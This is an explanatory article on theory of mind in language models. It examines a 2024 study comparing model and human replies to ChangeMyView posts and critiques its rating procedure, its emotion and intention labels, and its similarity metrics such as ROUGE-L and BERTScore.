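# How Well Language Models Reason About People's Intentions and Emotions in Open-Ended Writing, Compared with Humans

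## Theory of mind, open-ended writing and the comparison with humans

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to other people, and to use them to explain, predict or influence what those people do. The psychologist David Premack introduced the term in the 1970s, and much of the research since then has tested young children. In the 2020s researchers began to give the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and newer models pass many of them. Writing to change someone's mind requires more than passing such a test, because the writer has to infer from a few paragraphs what the reader feels and wants, and write accordingly. Research on how well models do this, and on how their replies compare with people's replies to the same post, is newer and less settled.

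A language model is a program that predicts text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that it learns from enormous collections of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one (a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow a prompt, the text a user gives it, such as a forum post with a request to answer it. A reasoning model has had extra training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The basic training task is not explicitly about other people's minds, which is one reason researchers still argue over what the test scores mean.

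### The parts of theory of mind

*Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) reviews 830 studies of children under six and identifies 220 measures. It sorts them by what the child has to understand about someone else: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what the person can see or hear), knowledge, beliefs, or non-literal talk such as sarcasm and white lies.

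For a person writing to a stranger, beliefs and knowledge go together, because the reader may believe something false or not know an important fact. Desires and intentions concern what the reader wants, which people often don't state in their writing. Emotions are even harder to infer, because people hide them, sometimes from themselves. Psychologists commonly call reasoning about beliefs and knowledge "cognitive theory of mind" and reasoning about emotions "affective theory of mind."

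Research has covered these states unevenly. In the review, 75.5% of the studies tested beliefs, 23.9% tested emotions and 4.3% tested intentions. The balance may be different in work on adults, but the classic tests that researchers carried over to language models come from the research tradition the review covers, and a good score on them mainly reflects success on questions about beliefs.

Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, separates cognitive empathy, which is understanding how another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Only cognitive empathy is part of theory of mind, so we can judge whether a model's reply takes account of a reader's hurt without deciding whether the model feels anything.

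### The Sally-Anne test, and why writing to someone is different

The best-known test of theory of mind uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The child knows the marble is in the box, so to answer "in the basket" the child has to keep Sally's belief separate from the facts. Most children manage this between the ages of three and five.

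Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a child can pass the Sally-Anne test without thinking about Sally's beliefs, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. They also call the test spectatorial because the child watches a scene and predicts how it ends but takes no part in it.

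Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, had already criticised psychologists for concentrating on prediction, such as foreseeing that someone stuck in traffic will be angry, when people also use the same knowledge to decide how to cheer that person up. Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind" for working out what another person knows and wants, and choosing words to change it. This requires some grasp of how mental states cause behaviour. Wu, Schulz and Saxe, in *How to Change a Mind*, argue that getting someone to do something requires instilling both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, whereas removing either one is enough to prevent the action. In Moore and colleagues' example, someone arguing for a vegan diet would do well to find out whether the other person cares about animals before presenting facts about farming.

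In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapt the Sally-Anne scene for a participant who must create a false belief by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. They suggest this might be harder than answering questions about a story, because a participant can take questions one at a time, whereas a plan has to achieve all its goals at once. The same seems true of a reply to a real person, where one clever rebuttal can offend the reader so much that the rest of the reply has no effect.

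*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between predicting someone's mental state and "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. A model might predict a person's mental state well but write the same reply it would have written without the prediction.

An open-ended reply, meaning free text written in answer to a prompt with no single correct answer, also can't be scored against an answer key. The question of where Sally will look has one correct answer, set by the experimenter who wrote the story. But nobody can look up what the reader "really" felt, and several quite different replies may all be good. Any score therefore depends on a choice about what to count.

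### ChangeMyView

Much of the research on persuasive replies uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Kal Turnbull, then a Scottish teenager, started it in 2013, and by March 2026 it had about 1.1 million visitors a week. According to Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) in *Winning Arguments*, the person who opens a discussion, called the original poster, must give reasons for the view in at least 500 characters and engage with the people who reply. Moderators enforce these rules and others against low-effort posts.

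Readers vote replies up or down, and the votes affect the order in which replies appear. The displayed score is upvotes minus downvotes, as Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-Like Reasoning?*, a comparison of human and model replies on the forum. When a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and explains how the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a count for each user.

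Votes and deltas therefore come from different people. An upvote shows that a reader liked a reply, but that reader may have agreed with it from the start. A delta comes from the person whose view the reply was meant to change. The change can be partial. The Next Web (2019) quotes a poster in a discussion of obesity and hospital treatment who gave a delta for a point that addressed "a small part of what I've been thinking". Even so, when Tan and colleagues looked at discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and some response from the original poster, they found that about 70% ended without a delta.

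*Attentive Interaction Model* (2018), a study of the same forum, draws on older theories of argument, which hold that persuasive arguments build on premises the hearer already accepts and appeal effectively to emotion. Both require some idea of what the hearer thinks and feels, which is why winning a delta calls for theory of mind. Malone (2017) reported an example for the American broadcaster NPR. Liz Weeks had argued on the forum that gifts should be judged by what they do for the recipient, which in her view favoured cash. People told her this was cold, but 35 pages of back and forth did not change her mind. She then gave a delta to someone who accepted her premise about the purpose of a gift but pointed out that people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves, so cash may fail by her own standard.

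Research on children has found similar results, with some complications. In *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022) asked 143 schoolchildren what they would say to a friend's mother to get the last slice of birthday cake. Arguments about the mother ("you are an excellent cook") earned more points than arguments about the child ("I am very hungry"). The children also took theory of mind tests, which included tasks about beliefs and emotions. In one emotion task, they heard about a character who hides his sadness because his classmates are mocking him. Scores on the emotion tasks had a modest correlation with persuasion scores (0.32) and predicted them, but scores on the belief tasks did not.

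This might suggest that understanding feelings matters more to a persuader than understanding beliefs, but the study doesn't fully support that conclusion. Earlier studies, some with younger children, did find a link between understanding beliefs and persuasion. Barajas and colleagues suspect that most children past six or seven understand beliefs well enough for the remaining differences not to matter. The scoring also gave extra points for arguments about mental states, which may have created part of the link the study found. The researchers graded the arguments but did not measure whether they would have persuaded anyone.

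Moore and colleagues argue that in open-ended persuasion, a writer can succeed in many ways without being sensitive to the other person, such as by using a familiar rhetorical technique or citing a statistic the reader hasn't seen. A delta is therefore weak evidence that the winner understood the poster.

### An invented post and two replies

The following post is invented, though it keeps to the forum's rules.

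> **CMV: You should never lend money to family.** That's what banks are for. A bank checks whether you can pay, writes the terms down, and doesn't sit across from you at Christmas. Two years ago I lent my brother $4,000 for a van. He has paid back $300, and these days we talk about the weather. It isn't about the money. I can manage without it. Last week my younger sister asked me for help with a rental deposit, and I think the fairest thing is one rule for everybody, so that nobody can take it personally. People say family should help each other, but in my experience they say it when they want something.

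The stated opinion is about loans. Underneath it there seems to be a feeling, hurt over the brother, which the poster half denies. There also seems to be a purpose: the sister is waiting for an answer, and a rule would let the poster refuse her without having to decide anything about her. An invented reply that deals with written terms answers only the argument:

> A blanket rule excludes good loans as well as bad ones. The van arrangement went wrong because it had no terms. It's best to write down the amount, the dates and what happens after a missed payment, and never to lend more than you can afford to lose. A deposit is also safer than a van, because the landlord normally returns it at the end of the lease, and your sister could sign it over to you.

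Another invented reply answers the argument and also takes up the brother:

> I agree that a loan with no terms is asking for trouble. But you say you can manage without the money, and it sounds worse to me that you and your brother only talk about the weather. Has he ever told you why he stopped paying? I doubt your sister will hear "one rule for everybody" as a rule, and she may feel she's being punished for what he did. Without that rule, you could still say no to her, or write down the terms and say yes, but your decision would be about her rather than your brother.

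The brother reply draws on a belief (that the loan caused the rift), an intention (to refuse without giving offence) and an emotion. It also starts from something the poster already accepts. It could be wrong on every count, since nothing in the text rules out that the poster got over the van long ago and really does just like rules. A careful writer would treat the guess as tentative, and the question about why the brother stopped paying is partly a way to check it.

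### Three meanings of "compared with humans"

A claim that models write as well as humans, or worse, can be about resemblance, understanding or effect.

Resemblance concerns only the text, and researchers usually express it as a similarity score, which measures how closely a model's text matches human-written texts in wording or meaning. Suppose that most people who answered the post about family loans recommended a written contract. The written-terms reply would then score well. The brother reply would score lower because few of the others mention the weather or the sister's feelings, even though it shows more attention to the poster. Formatting can also reduce resemblance. If the brother reply were rewritten as five bullet points under headings, it would no longer read like a forum comment, although it would still contain every inference about the poster.

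Understanding concerns what the reply shows about the writer's grasp of the reader. Even a perfect match with human text would not settle whether a model has that grasp. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes matching people's behaviour from matching the computation behind it, and warns that there will probably never be a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. A model could produce the line about the weather because it had worked out that the poster was hurt, or because advice columns in its training data often include similar lines. One reply isn't enough to show which explanation is right. A better test would be to change the details of the post and see whether the reply changes to suit.

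Effect is whether the reader's view changes, and it can conflict with both of the others. The written-terms reply might well earn the delta if the poster had never thought of having the deposit signed over. The brother reply might fail to earn it, because a person who writes "it isn't about the money" may not want a stranger to explain what the real issue is.

Tan and colleagues print two human replies to a forum poster who thought drivers should choose their own speed. The replies share much of their vocabulary. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how a court would assign blame. The other asked the poster to imagine driving 65 miles an hour and coming up behind someone doing 40, and won the delta. Because people wrote both replies, resemblance to human text can't explain the difference in effect. It's also unclear whether understanding explains it, because the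 winning reply was longer, and longer replies win more often on the forum generally. Timing matters too, since in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth.

Each kind of comparison also needs its own human baseline, the score humans get on the same task under the same scoring. These baselines can be lower than one might expect. In a pilot by Tan and colleagues, people read pairs of original posts and tried to pick the one whose author had turned out to be open to persuasion, but they did no better than chance. The baseline also depends on which humans are tested. Slater and colleagues recruited 40 people online for their version of the Sally-Anne scene and admitted only those who had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, partly to screen out people who had misunderstood the interface. This precaution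 is sensible, but it limits the baseline to people who could already do the basic task. On ChangeMyView, the humans are whoever chose to reply, and a study that keeps only the most upvoted replies selects the ones other readers liked, which may not be the ones that changed the poster's mind.

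## The 2024 ChangeMyView study of human and model replies

In June 2024, Amirizaniani and colleagues at the University of Washington published a comparison of human and model replies to ChangeMyView posts. Most earlier tests of theory of mind in language models had used multiple-choice or short-answer questions. The group examined whether models could account for a person's intentions and emotions when writing freely, and how closely their replies matched people's. They concluded that even the best model they tested fell short of people, and that telling the models the poster's emotion and intention helped but did not close the gap.

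The 2024 study tested GPT-4 and two much smaller models, Zephyr-7B and Llama2-Chat-13B. All three are long out of date, and none is a reasoning model. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models cope better when researchers reword a prompt or alter a task, probably because they find the correct solution more reliably rather than because they have a new kind of theory of mind. The 2024 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can write. The study's design matters more, because anyone who compares free-text replies faces the same problems.

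### The posts and the prompt

The researchers collected the 1,000 most recent posts on the forum, the oldest from February 2024. They say the models' training data ended before then, so no model could have memorised the posts. They dropped posts with fewer than five replies and cleaned the data, which left 845 posts. For each post they took the five replies with the highest net votes, regardless of deltas, and accepted only replies with positive scores. This gave them 4,225 human replies.

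Each model then wrote five replies to each post. The first prompt, which asked only for "five reasoning answers" to the question, produced generic and irrelevant text. The final prompt included the post's title and full text and asked the model to imagine being a Reddit user who comes across the post on ChangeMyView. It asked for five reasoned responses that would persuade the original poster and told the model to work step by step. It did not mention emotions or intentions.

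The two sets of five replies were written under different conditions. On the forum, different people usually write the top replies, and each can see what others have already posted. A model wrote all five in answer to one request, which probably encouraged it to spread its arguments across them. Length was less of a problem for the comparison, at least with GPT-4. Both human and GPT-4 replies were typically around 50 words, though human replies varied more and ran to as many as 400. The two smaller models' replies varied more in length than GPT-4's.

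### What the assessors judged

For the human assessment, the researchers randomly selected 100 posts, which gave 500 replies from each model and 1,500 in all. They trained ten computer science graduate students as assessors. Two assessors independently rated each reply for "reasoning correctness", considering whether it addressed the question, stayed relevant, represented the information accurately, avoided logical errors and reached a clear, well-supported conclusion.

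At first the assessors used a five-point scale, and the two ratings matched only 45.1% of the time. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The researchers wanted at least 0.61, along with matching ratings on 80% of replies. The five-point scale gave a kappa of 0.35. A three-point scale raised it to 0.48, with 61.7% of ratings matching, and only a plain yes or no met both targets, at 0.66 and 83.7%. (Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52% of replies.)

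Switching to yes-or-no ratings was a reasonable fix, but it lost information. Two assessors who would have scored a reply three and five out of five might both say yes, even though they still disagree about how good it is. A reply that falls just short and a very poor one also both count as no.

On this scale, the assessors found adequate reasoning in 23.5% of Zephyr's replies, 28.2% of Llama 2's and 35.7% of GPT-4's. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. To two decimal places, the published figures don't correspond to a whole number of replies out of 500 or ratings out of 1,000. The researchers describe them as the assessors' consensus, but don't explain how they handled replies whose two assessors disagreed.

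A more serious problem is that the assessors rated no human replies, so there is no baseline for judging whether GPT-4's 35.7% is low. Human replies might have scored low too, because popular comments on the forum are often a few sentences long, and one that consists of a single sharp question has no "well-supported conclusion". If the students had passed 30% of the human replies, GPT-4 would have been slightly ahead. Amirizaniani and colleagues write that human evaluators consistently find model replies lacking in the depth and nuance of human reasoning, but they cite other papers for this, and their own assessors answered only one yes-or-no question about the model replies.

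The criterion also assesses logic rather than understanding of other people's minds. Of the replies to the invented post about family loans, the one about written terms would probably pass, since it is relevant, sound and ends in clear advice. The one about the brother might not, because it includes a guess that the sister will feel punished. The post never mentions this, and a strict assessor could mark it down as misrepresenting the information. So a reply could lose its "yes" by showing more interest in the poster.

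The reverse can also happen. A reply may reflect a perfect understanding of the poster and still fail because its argument about, say, tenancy law is bad. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* warns in general terms that models can pass or fail a test for reasons its designers did not intend, which can easily happen with a criterion this broad.

### Adding the poster's emotion and intention

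For the second round, the researchers used smaller language models to label each post, and put the labels into the prompt.

The emotion label came from a classifier trained on GoEmotions, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The classifier ranks up to 28 emotions by how likely they are to apply to a text, and the researchers kept the top one. They then sorted the 28 emotions into positive, negative and neutral groups, and used the group as a second label, the post's "sentiment".

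For intention, the researchers used a classifier trained on a dataset of 150 intents for task-oriented dialogue systems, which help users with specific tasks such as booking a table. When a post fitted none of the 150, the classifier labelled it "out of scope", and the researchers took the words in the post that had contributed most to that label.

The new prompt repeated the old one and added a request to consider the user's intent, the user's emotion and the post's sentiment. It ended with another instruction to think step by step. The researchers call this "prompt tuning", a term that often refers to a kind of training, but they changed only the wording of the prompt, not the three models.

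For the family loans post, the added line might have given the emotion as "disappointment" and the sentiment as "negative". Both labels would be correct, but the model would still have to work out from the post itself that the disappointment is about the brother more than the $4,000. The intention label would probably have been less useful. A list of requests for task-oriented systems is unlikely to include "wants a fair-sounding way to refuse a sister", so the classifier might have returned something about banking or a few words copied from the post.

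Even so, the ratings went up when the models wrote new replies to the same 100 posts. The assessors found adequate reasoning in 29.4% of Zephyr's replies, 35.1% of Llama 2's and 43.2% of GPT-4's. Amirizaniani and colleagues report improvements of 5.91%, 6.9% and 7.52%, but these are percentage points. Relative to each model's original score, the improvements are about 25%, 24% and 21%, so GPT-4 had the largest gain in percentage points but the smallest relative gain.

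Part of the rise may have come from the assessors. They rated all the replies to the original prompt in the first round and all the replies to the new prompt in the second, so if they became slightly more lenient between rounds, the result would look like an improvement in the models. A small shift would be enough, since the two assessors disagreed about roughly one reply in six in the first round, more than twice the largest gain.

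The researchers made sure that nobody rated the same post in both rounds, which addresses familiarity with the posts but not a change in the assessors' standards between rounds. They also wanted assessors who were "well-versed in the goal and the task", so the assessors may have known what the second round was supposed to show. Mixing the old and new replies together, unlabeled, would have removed both concerns. Agreement improved in the second round to 86.2% of ratings and a kappa of 0.72, possibly because the new replies were easier to judge, or only because the assessors had had more practice.

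### Similarity to the human replies

The other half of the evaluation, which covered all 845 posts, compared each model reply with the five human replies to the same post. The researchers kept the score for the closest match and averaged those scores. They used four similarity metrics: ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, and BLEURT, BERTScore and MoverScore, which use language models to estimate closeness in meaning.

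With the original prompt, GPT-4 ranked first on all four scores. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.279, against 0.244 for Llama 2 and 0.240 for Zephyr. Its lead over both was statistically significant on every score except BERTScore, where none of the differences between the three models was significant. The order broadly agrees with the assessors' ratings.

The researchers then added the labels one at a time and finally all together. Amirizaniani and colleagues reported the following GPT-4 scores in their tables.

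| Added to the prompt | ROUGE-L | BLEURT | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.593 | 0.310 |
| Sentiment | 0.286 | 0.428 | 0.599 | 0.316 |
| Emotion | 0.291 | 0.456 | 0.627 | 0.350 |
| Intention | 0.300 | 0.452 | 0.631 | 0.368 |
| All three | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.661 | 0.402 |

The smaller models improved too. With all three labels, Zephyr's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.240 to 0.312 and Llama 2's from 0.244 to 0.299.

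The paper's text gives different figures from its tables for GPT-4 with all three labels, 0.327 for ROUGE-L and 0.472 for BLEURT. The tables are probably right, because the reported improvements (7.88% and 6.94%) match their figures and not the text's. These "percentages" are again differences in points, here between scores on a 0-to-1 scale, multiplied by 100. The 7.88% improvement is a rise from 0.279 to 0.357, which is a relative increase of about 28%.

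The researchers published significance tests for the differences between models but not for the gains from the labels. The largest gains are probably not due to chance, because GPT-4's lead of 0.035 over Llama 2 on ROUGE-L was significant, and its gain from the labels on that score was more than twice as large. The cause of that gain is much less certain.

The intention label helped more than any other single label. It beat emotion in 11 of the 12 comparisons (three models on four scores), though often narrowly, and the one exception was GPT-4 on BLEURT. This result is strange if the labels worked by giving the models information about the poster, because the intention classifier was the one least suited to the forum.

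One possible explanation is that many posts were labeled out of scope, so the "intention" in the prompt was only a few prominent words from the post. Repeating those words could keep a reply closer to the post's topic and vocabulary, and so closer to the human replies, without conveying anything about what the poster wanted. This is a guess, because the paper includes no examples of the labels.

The sentiment label made very little difference, and Zephyr's BLEURT score even fell slightly, from 0.397 to 0.391. Amirizaniani and colleagues suggest that this was because most posts were labelled neutral, which gives a model little information. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why emotion raised GPT-4's BLEURT score by 0.045 when sentiment raised it by only 0.017. The sentiment label was only a coarser version of the emotion label, so if most posts were neutral in sentiment, their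 top emotion must also have belonged to the neutral group. Some emotion labels in that group may still have been informative (curiosity or surprise, for example, if the researchers put them there).

A control condition would have helped to settle this, but the researchers never gave the models wrong labels, such as "joy" for the post about family loans, or irrelevant ones taken from another post. If wrong labels had raised the scores as much as the right ones, the benefit would have come from something other than their content, perhaps just a longer prompt with more instructions. Lower scores with wrong labels would have been decent evidence that the models were using the labels' information about the poster.

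The second "think step by step" is a similar complication, because the new prompt changed two things at once. It may not matter much for the similarity scores. The sentiment-only prompt seems to have followed the same template, and its scores hardly moved, so if it also repeated the instruction, the repetition had almost no effect. The assessors' ratings can't be checked this way, because the second round used only the prompt with all the labels.

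*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) later tested step-by-step reasoning and reminders about mental states separately. A small model, Qwen-7B, correctly answered 50.7% of questions about a character's behaviour with an ordinary prompt, 46.6% when it reasoned step by step, and 62.0% with a reminder about mental states. A reminder can therefore help where step-by-step reasoning does not, at least on test questions.

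### Emotions in the replies

The researchers also looked at the emotions in human and model replies. They report that human replies covered a broader range, while the models' replies were mainly admiring, approving, neutral or curious. They list eight categories for humans: admiration, caring, approval, desire, disappointment, anger, sadness and neutral. They list five for GPT-4, all of which are also on the human list except curiosity. They list six for Llama 2, including joy and annoyance, and only joy for Zephyr.

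Anger, sadness and disappointment appear only on the human list, but the table behind it reports p-values rather than counts. A p-value indicates how easily chance could have produced a difference. The p-values seem to come from tests of whether each emotion was linked to positive, negative or neutral sentiment. An emotion could be common in a model's replies and still miss the list because it appeared equally often with all three. GPT-4 may have expressed sadness rarely, or about as often as people did but without a clear pattern.

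The researchers infer from Zephyr's single entry that it is "less emotionally developed" than the other models, but the table can't support that. A narrow emotional range in the replies also wouldn't prove that a model understands the poster's feelings poorly, because someone who answers an angry post calmly may have noticed the anger and decided not to add to it.

### The researchers' conclusion and their stated limits

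Amirizaniani and colleagues present their results as evidence against two well-known 2023 claims, one by Michal Kosinski and one by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, that recent models had reached a high level of theory of mind. They call both claims overly broad because the claims were based on a small number of examples and on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. That criticism is fair, and asking for free text was a sensible response. But the results don't establish the opposite claim either. The ratings have no human baseline. The similarity scores also lack a comparable baseline, because the researchers did not measure how closely the five human replies to a post resemble each other, so it is unknown how far 0.357 is from what a person would score.

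The researchers acknowledge that their human replies come from Reddit users writing in English, who may not represent people in general. They also accept that this reasoning is subjective and that many replies to a post can be valid. They used five human replies per post to reduce this problem, but think it probably still explains some of the gap between models and people. This weakens the main finding more than they acknowledge, because a model's reply can differ from all five human replies without being worse.

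They also say they could not tell whether the models take mental states into account when the prompt doesn't mention them, and they leave that for future work. This was close to their original question. The classifiers produced their labels from the poster's own writing, all of which was already in the original prompt, so the labels gave the models no new evidence about the poster. If the labels did help, the models may have failed to detect the emotion in the post, or they may have detected it but not used it until the prompt told them to. Finding out would require reading the original replies for signs of the poster's state of mind, such as whether any reply to the loans post mentions the brother. Neither the assessors' criterion nor the similarity scores test for this.

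## How similarity to human replies is scored and what the scores show

Amirizaniani and colleagues used human replies as the benchmark and treated differences between the models' replies and human ones as evidence of weak theory of mind. Whether this inference is valid depends on what the scores measure and how similar people's replies usually are to each other.

### Overlap in wording

Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced ROUGE-L in 2004 to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. It then combines two fractions:

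precision = length of the common subsequence ÷ number of words in the model's reply

recall = length of the common subsequence ÷ number of words in the human reply

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a person answers the post about family loans with "Put the loan terms in writing", and a model writes "You should always put the terms in writing first". The longest common subsequence is "put the terms in writing", which has five words. Precision is 5 ÷ 9 (0.56), recall is 5 ÷ 6 (0.83), and F1 is 0.67.

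If the model had written "Never put the loan terms in writing", F1 would be 0.92, although the advice is the opposite. "Get a signed contract" gives similar advice but would score zero. In a similar example from Lin, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against "police killed the gunman".

### Closeness in meaning

The other scores in the 2024 study rely on language models to get past exact wording. Most of them use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word or a passage, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

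cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The top line of the formula multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but for the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the formula gives 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical lists give 1.

BERTScore compares two texts by giving each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, averages the similarities to get precision and recall, and combines these into F1. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the advantage over older word-overlap scores with the sentence "people like foreign cars". The older scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars".

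The score labelled BERTScore in the 2024 study seems to be a different measure. Amirizaniani and colleagues describe it as cosine similarity using all-mpnet-base-v2, a model that normally produces one embedding for a whole sentence or paragraph. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) lists sentence-level cosine similarity and BERTScore as separate metrics. A single embedding for a whole reply tends to reflect its topic, so a kind reply about family loans and an insulting one might get similar scores. This could be why the score showed no significant difference between the three models, which all answered the same posts.

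MoverScore measures how far the words of one text must move, in embedding space, to match the words of the other. Rarer words carry more weight, and the score uses the matching with the smallest total weighted distance. BERTScore pairs each word with a single partner, whereas MoverScore can match several words to one. In *MoverScore*, Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) want a text to score lower if it contains more than the reference does. This is sensible for a summary, but in a persuasive reply the extra material could be a point nobody else had noticed.

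BLEURT is a model trained to predict the rating a person would give a text when comparing it with a reference. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) first trained it on about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia passages, then on human ratings, mostly of translations. On a 2017 translation benchmark, its scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for a version of BLEU, an older score based on word overlap. Good results on translation don't tell us much about forum replies, though, because a reply to a ChangeMyView post has no source text that fixes what it should say.

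None of these numbers is a percentage of human-likeness. Zhang and colleagues found that raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range, and made them easier to read by subtracting the average score of random sentence pairs, b:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

If unrelated replies scored 0.5 on the 2024 study's version, rescaling the scores to put unrelated replies at 0 and a perfect match at 1 would lower GPT-4's score from 0.593 to 0.19, and its score with all the labels from 0.661 to 0.32. The 0.5 is hypothetical, but the researchers could have found the real figure by comparing each model reply with human replies to a different post.

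### From a grid of scores to one number

The 2024 study compared five model replies with five human replies to each post, which gave 25 scores for each metric. It then averaged the best score for each model reply. The invented grid below does the same with three replies of each kind to the post about family loans.

| Model reply | Human reply: write a contract | Human reply: make it a gift | Human reply: talk to your brother | Best match |
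|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the terms | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Lend only what you can lose | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Have the deposit signed over | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The final score is (0.42 + 0.33 + 0.30) ÷ 3, or 0.35. All three model replies were closest to the same human reply, the one about a contract. Ignoring the brother didn't lower the model's score, because the method doesn't check whether each human reply has a similar model reply. Matching each human reply to its closest model reply instead would give (0.42 + 0.24 + 0.15) ÷ 3, or 0.27, and the low score for the reply about the brother would show that the model had left him out.

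Scoring a model reply by its closest match among the human replies is reasonable when many different replies can be good, since the model reply needs to resemble only one of them. However, adding more human replies can raise the score but never lower it, so scores from studies with different numbers of human replies aren't comparable.

### The missing human-to-human baseline

The 2024 study's missing human baseline matters because two good human replies to one post can share few words and make quite different points.

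Lin had already described a way to calculate such a baseline. Each of the five human replies is scored by its best match among the other four, and the average of the five scores is the human baseline. For a fair comparison, the model replies should also be compared with four human replies at a time, with a different one left out each time. The 2024 study already had the data to do this. Five replies make ten pairs, so 845 posts would have required 8,450 comparisons, fewer than the 21,125 used to calculate each model's score for a single prompt.

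Scoring the human replies against each other on ROUGE-L could have changed the study's conclusion. If they had scored 0.50, GPT-4's 0.279 would have been far lower. If they had scored 0.30, GPT-4's replies would have been nearly as similar to the human replies as those were to each other, and GPT-4's score with all the labels (0.357) would have been higher than the human one.

There is reason to suspect that the human figure would be low. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that people's answers to creative prompts, such as thinking of new uses for a table, varied much more in meaning than models' answers did. Arguments about a specific post probably vary less. Low overlap also seems to be normal when models answer questions from Reddit. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), four open models answered 11,515 Reddit questions and scored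 between 0.57% and 7.58% on BLEU-1, which counts single words shared with a reference. A model with 20 billion parameters scored lower than two models less than half its size.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?*, scored people's and models' answers to research ethics cases by their similarity to an expert's opinion on each case. The four people, who had no special expertise, generally scored lower than most of the models, by a wide margin on wording and a smaller one on meaning. By the reasoning of the 2024 study, those four people would fall short of human-like reasoning. The test was small, and language models had first rewritten the experts' opinions in a fixed format, which probably helped the models, but the results do show that people can score poorly on similarity to other people's answers.

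The choice of human text can also affect the results. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) replaced one approved human answer with another on a set of factual questions. The main conclusions held, but two of the models switched places in the ranking. *Real or Robotic?* (2024), a study of models that imitate chatbot users, collected new human text as well as using existing text. Twelve people who had not written the original conversations were given the same task as the models, writing the user's next message. For ChangeMyView, the equivalent would be to give new people the post and the model's prompt and ask them for five replies each.

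### High scores without understanding, and the reverse

Suppose one of the human replies to the post about family loans is this:

> If you lend your sister the deposit, write the terms down so nobody can take it personally.

A model could write:

> If you lend your sister the money, write the terms down so you can take her to court.

The two replies have 13 words in common in the same order, and ROUGE-L gives 0.74. But the poster said that it wasn't about the money and was looking for a way to avoid offending anyone. Threatening to sue the sister misreads nearly everything in the post. Now compare:

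> It sounds as though you miss your brother. Refusing her won't bring him back.

Only "you" and "your" match, so the score is 0.13. The guess about the brother may be wrong, but the reply does take the line about the weather into account. Embedding-based scores would probably rank the two replies in the same order, because the reply about court has the same topic and most of the same phrasing as the human one.

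A reply's score also depends on which comments Reddit users upvoted, and those comments may not show much understanding of the poster. Inferring poor theory of mind from low similarity assumes that the human replies reflect the poster's state of mind and that a good reply would reflect it in a similar way. The 2024 study did not test either assumption.

### What similarity scores are good for

Software can score similarity much faster than people can rate replies. Amirizaniani and colleagues tested three models with five versions of the prompt, producing 63,375 replies, far more than ten students could have read. Lin cites an estimate that even simple human ratings for one large evaluation of summaries would take over 3,000 hours. Similarity scores are also repeatable, because anyone with the same texts and software should get the same numbers, whereas human assessors can become more lenient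 from one week to the next.

Averages over many replies can also reveal systematic differences too small for a reader to notice. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how similar replies were to the message they answered. Model replies were closer to the message than human replies were, in both wording and meaning. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the difference was 0.046 in wording and 0.053 in meaning. The comparison is valid because the human replies were scored the same way and the claim is only that people and models write differently.

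### Human raters and the poster's own verdict

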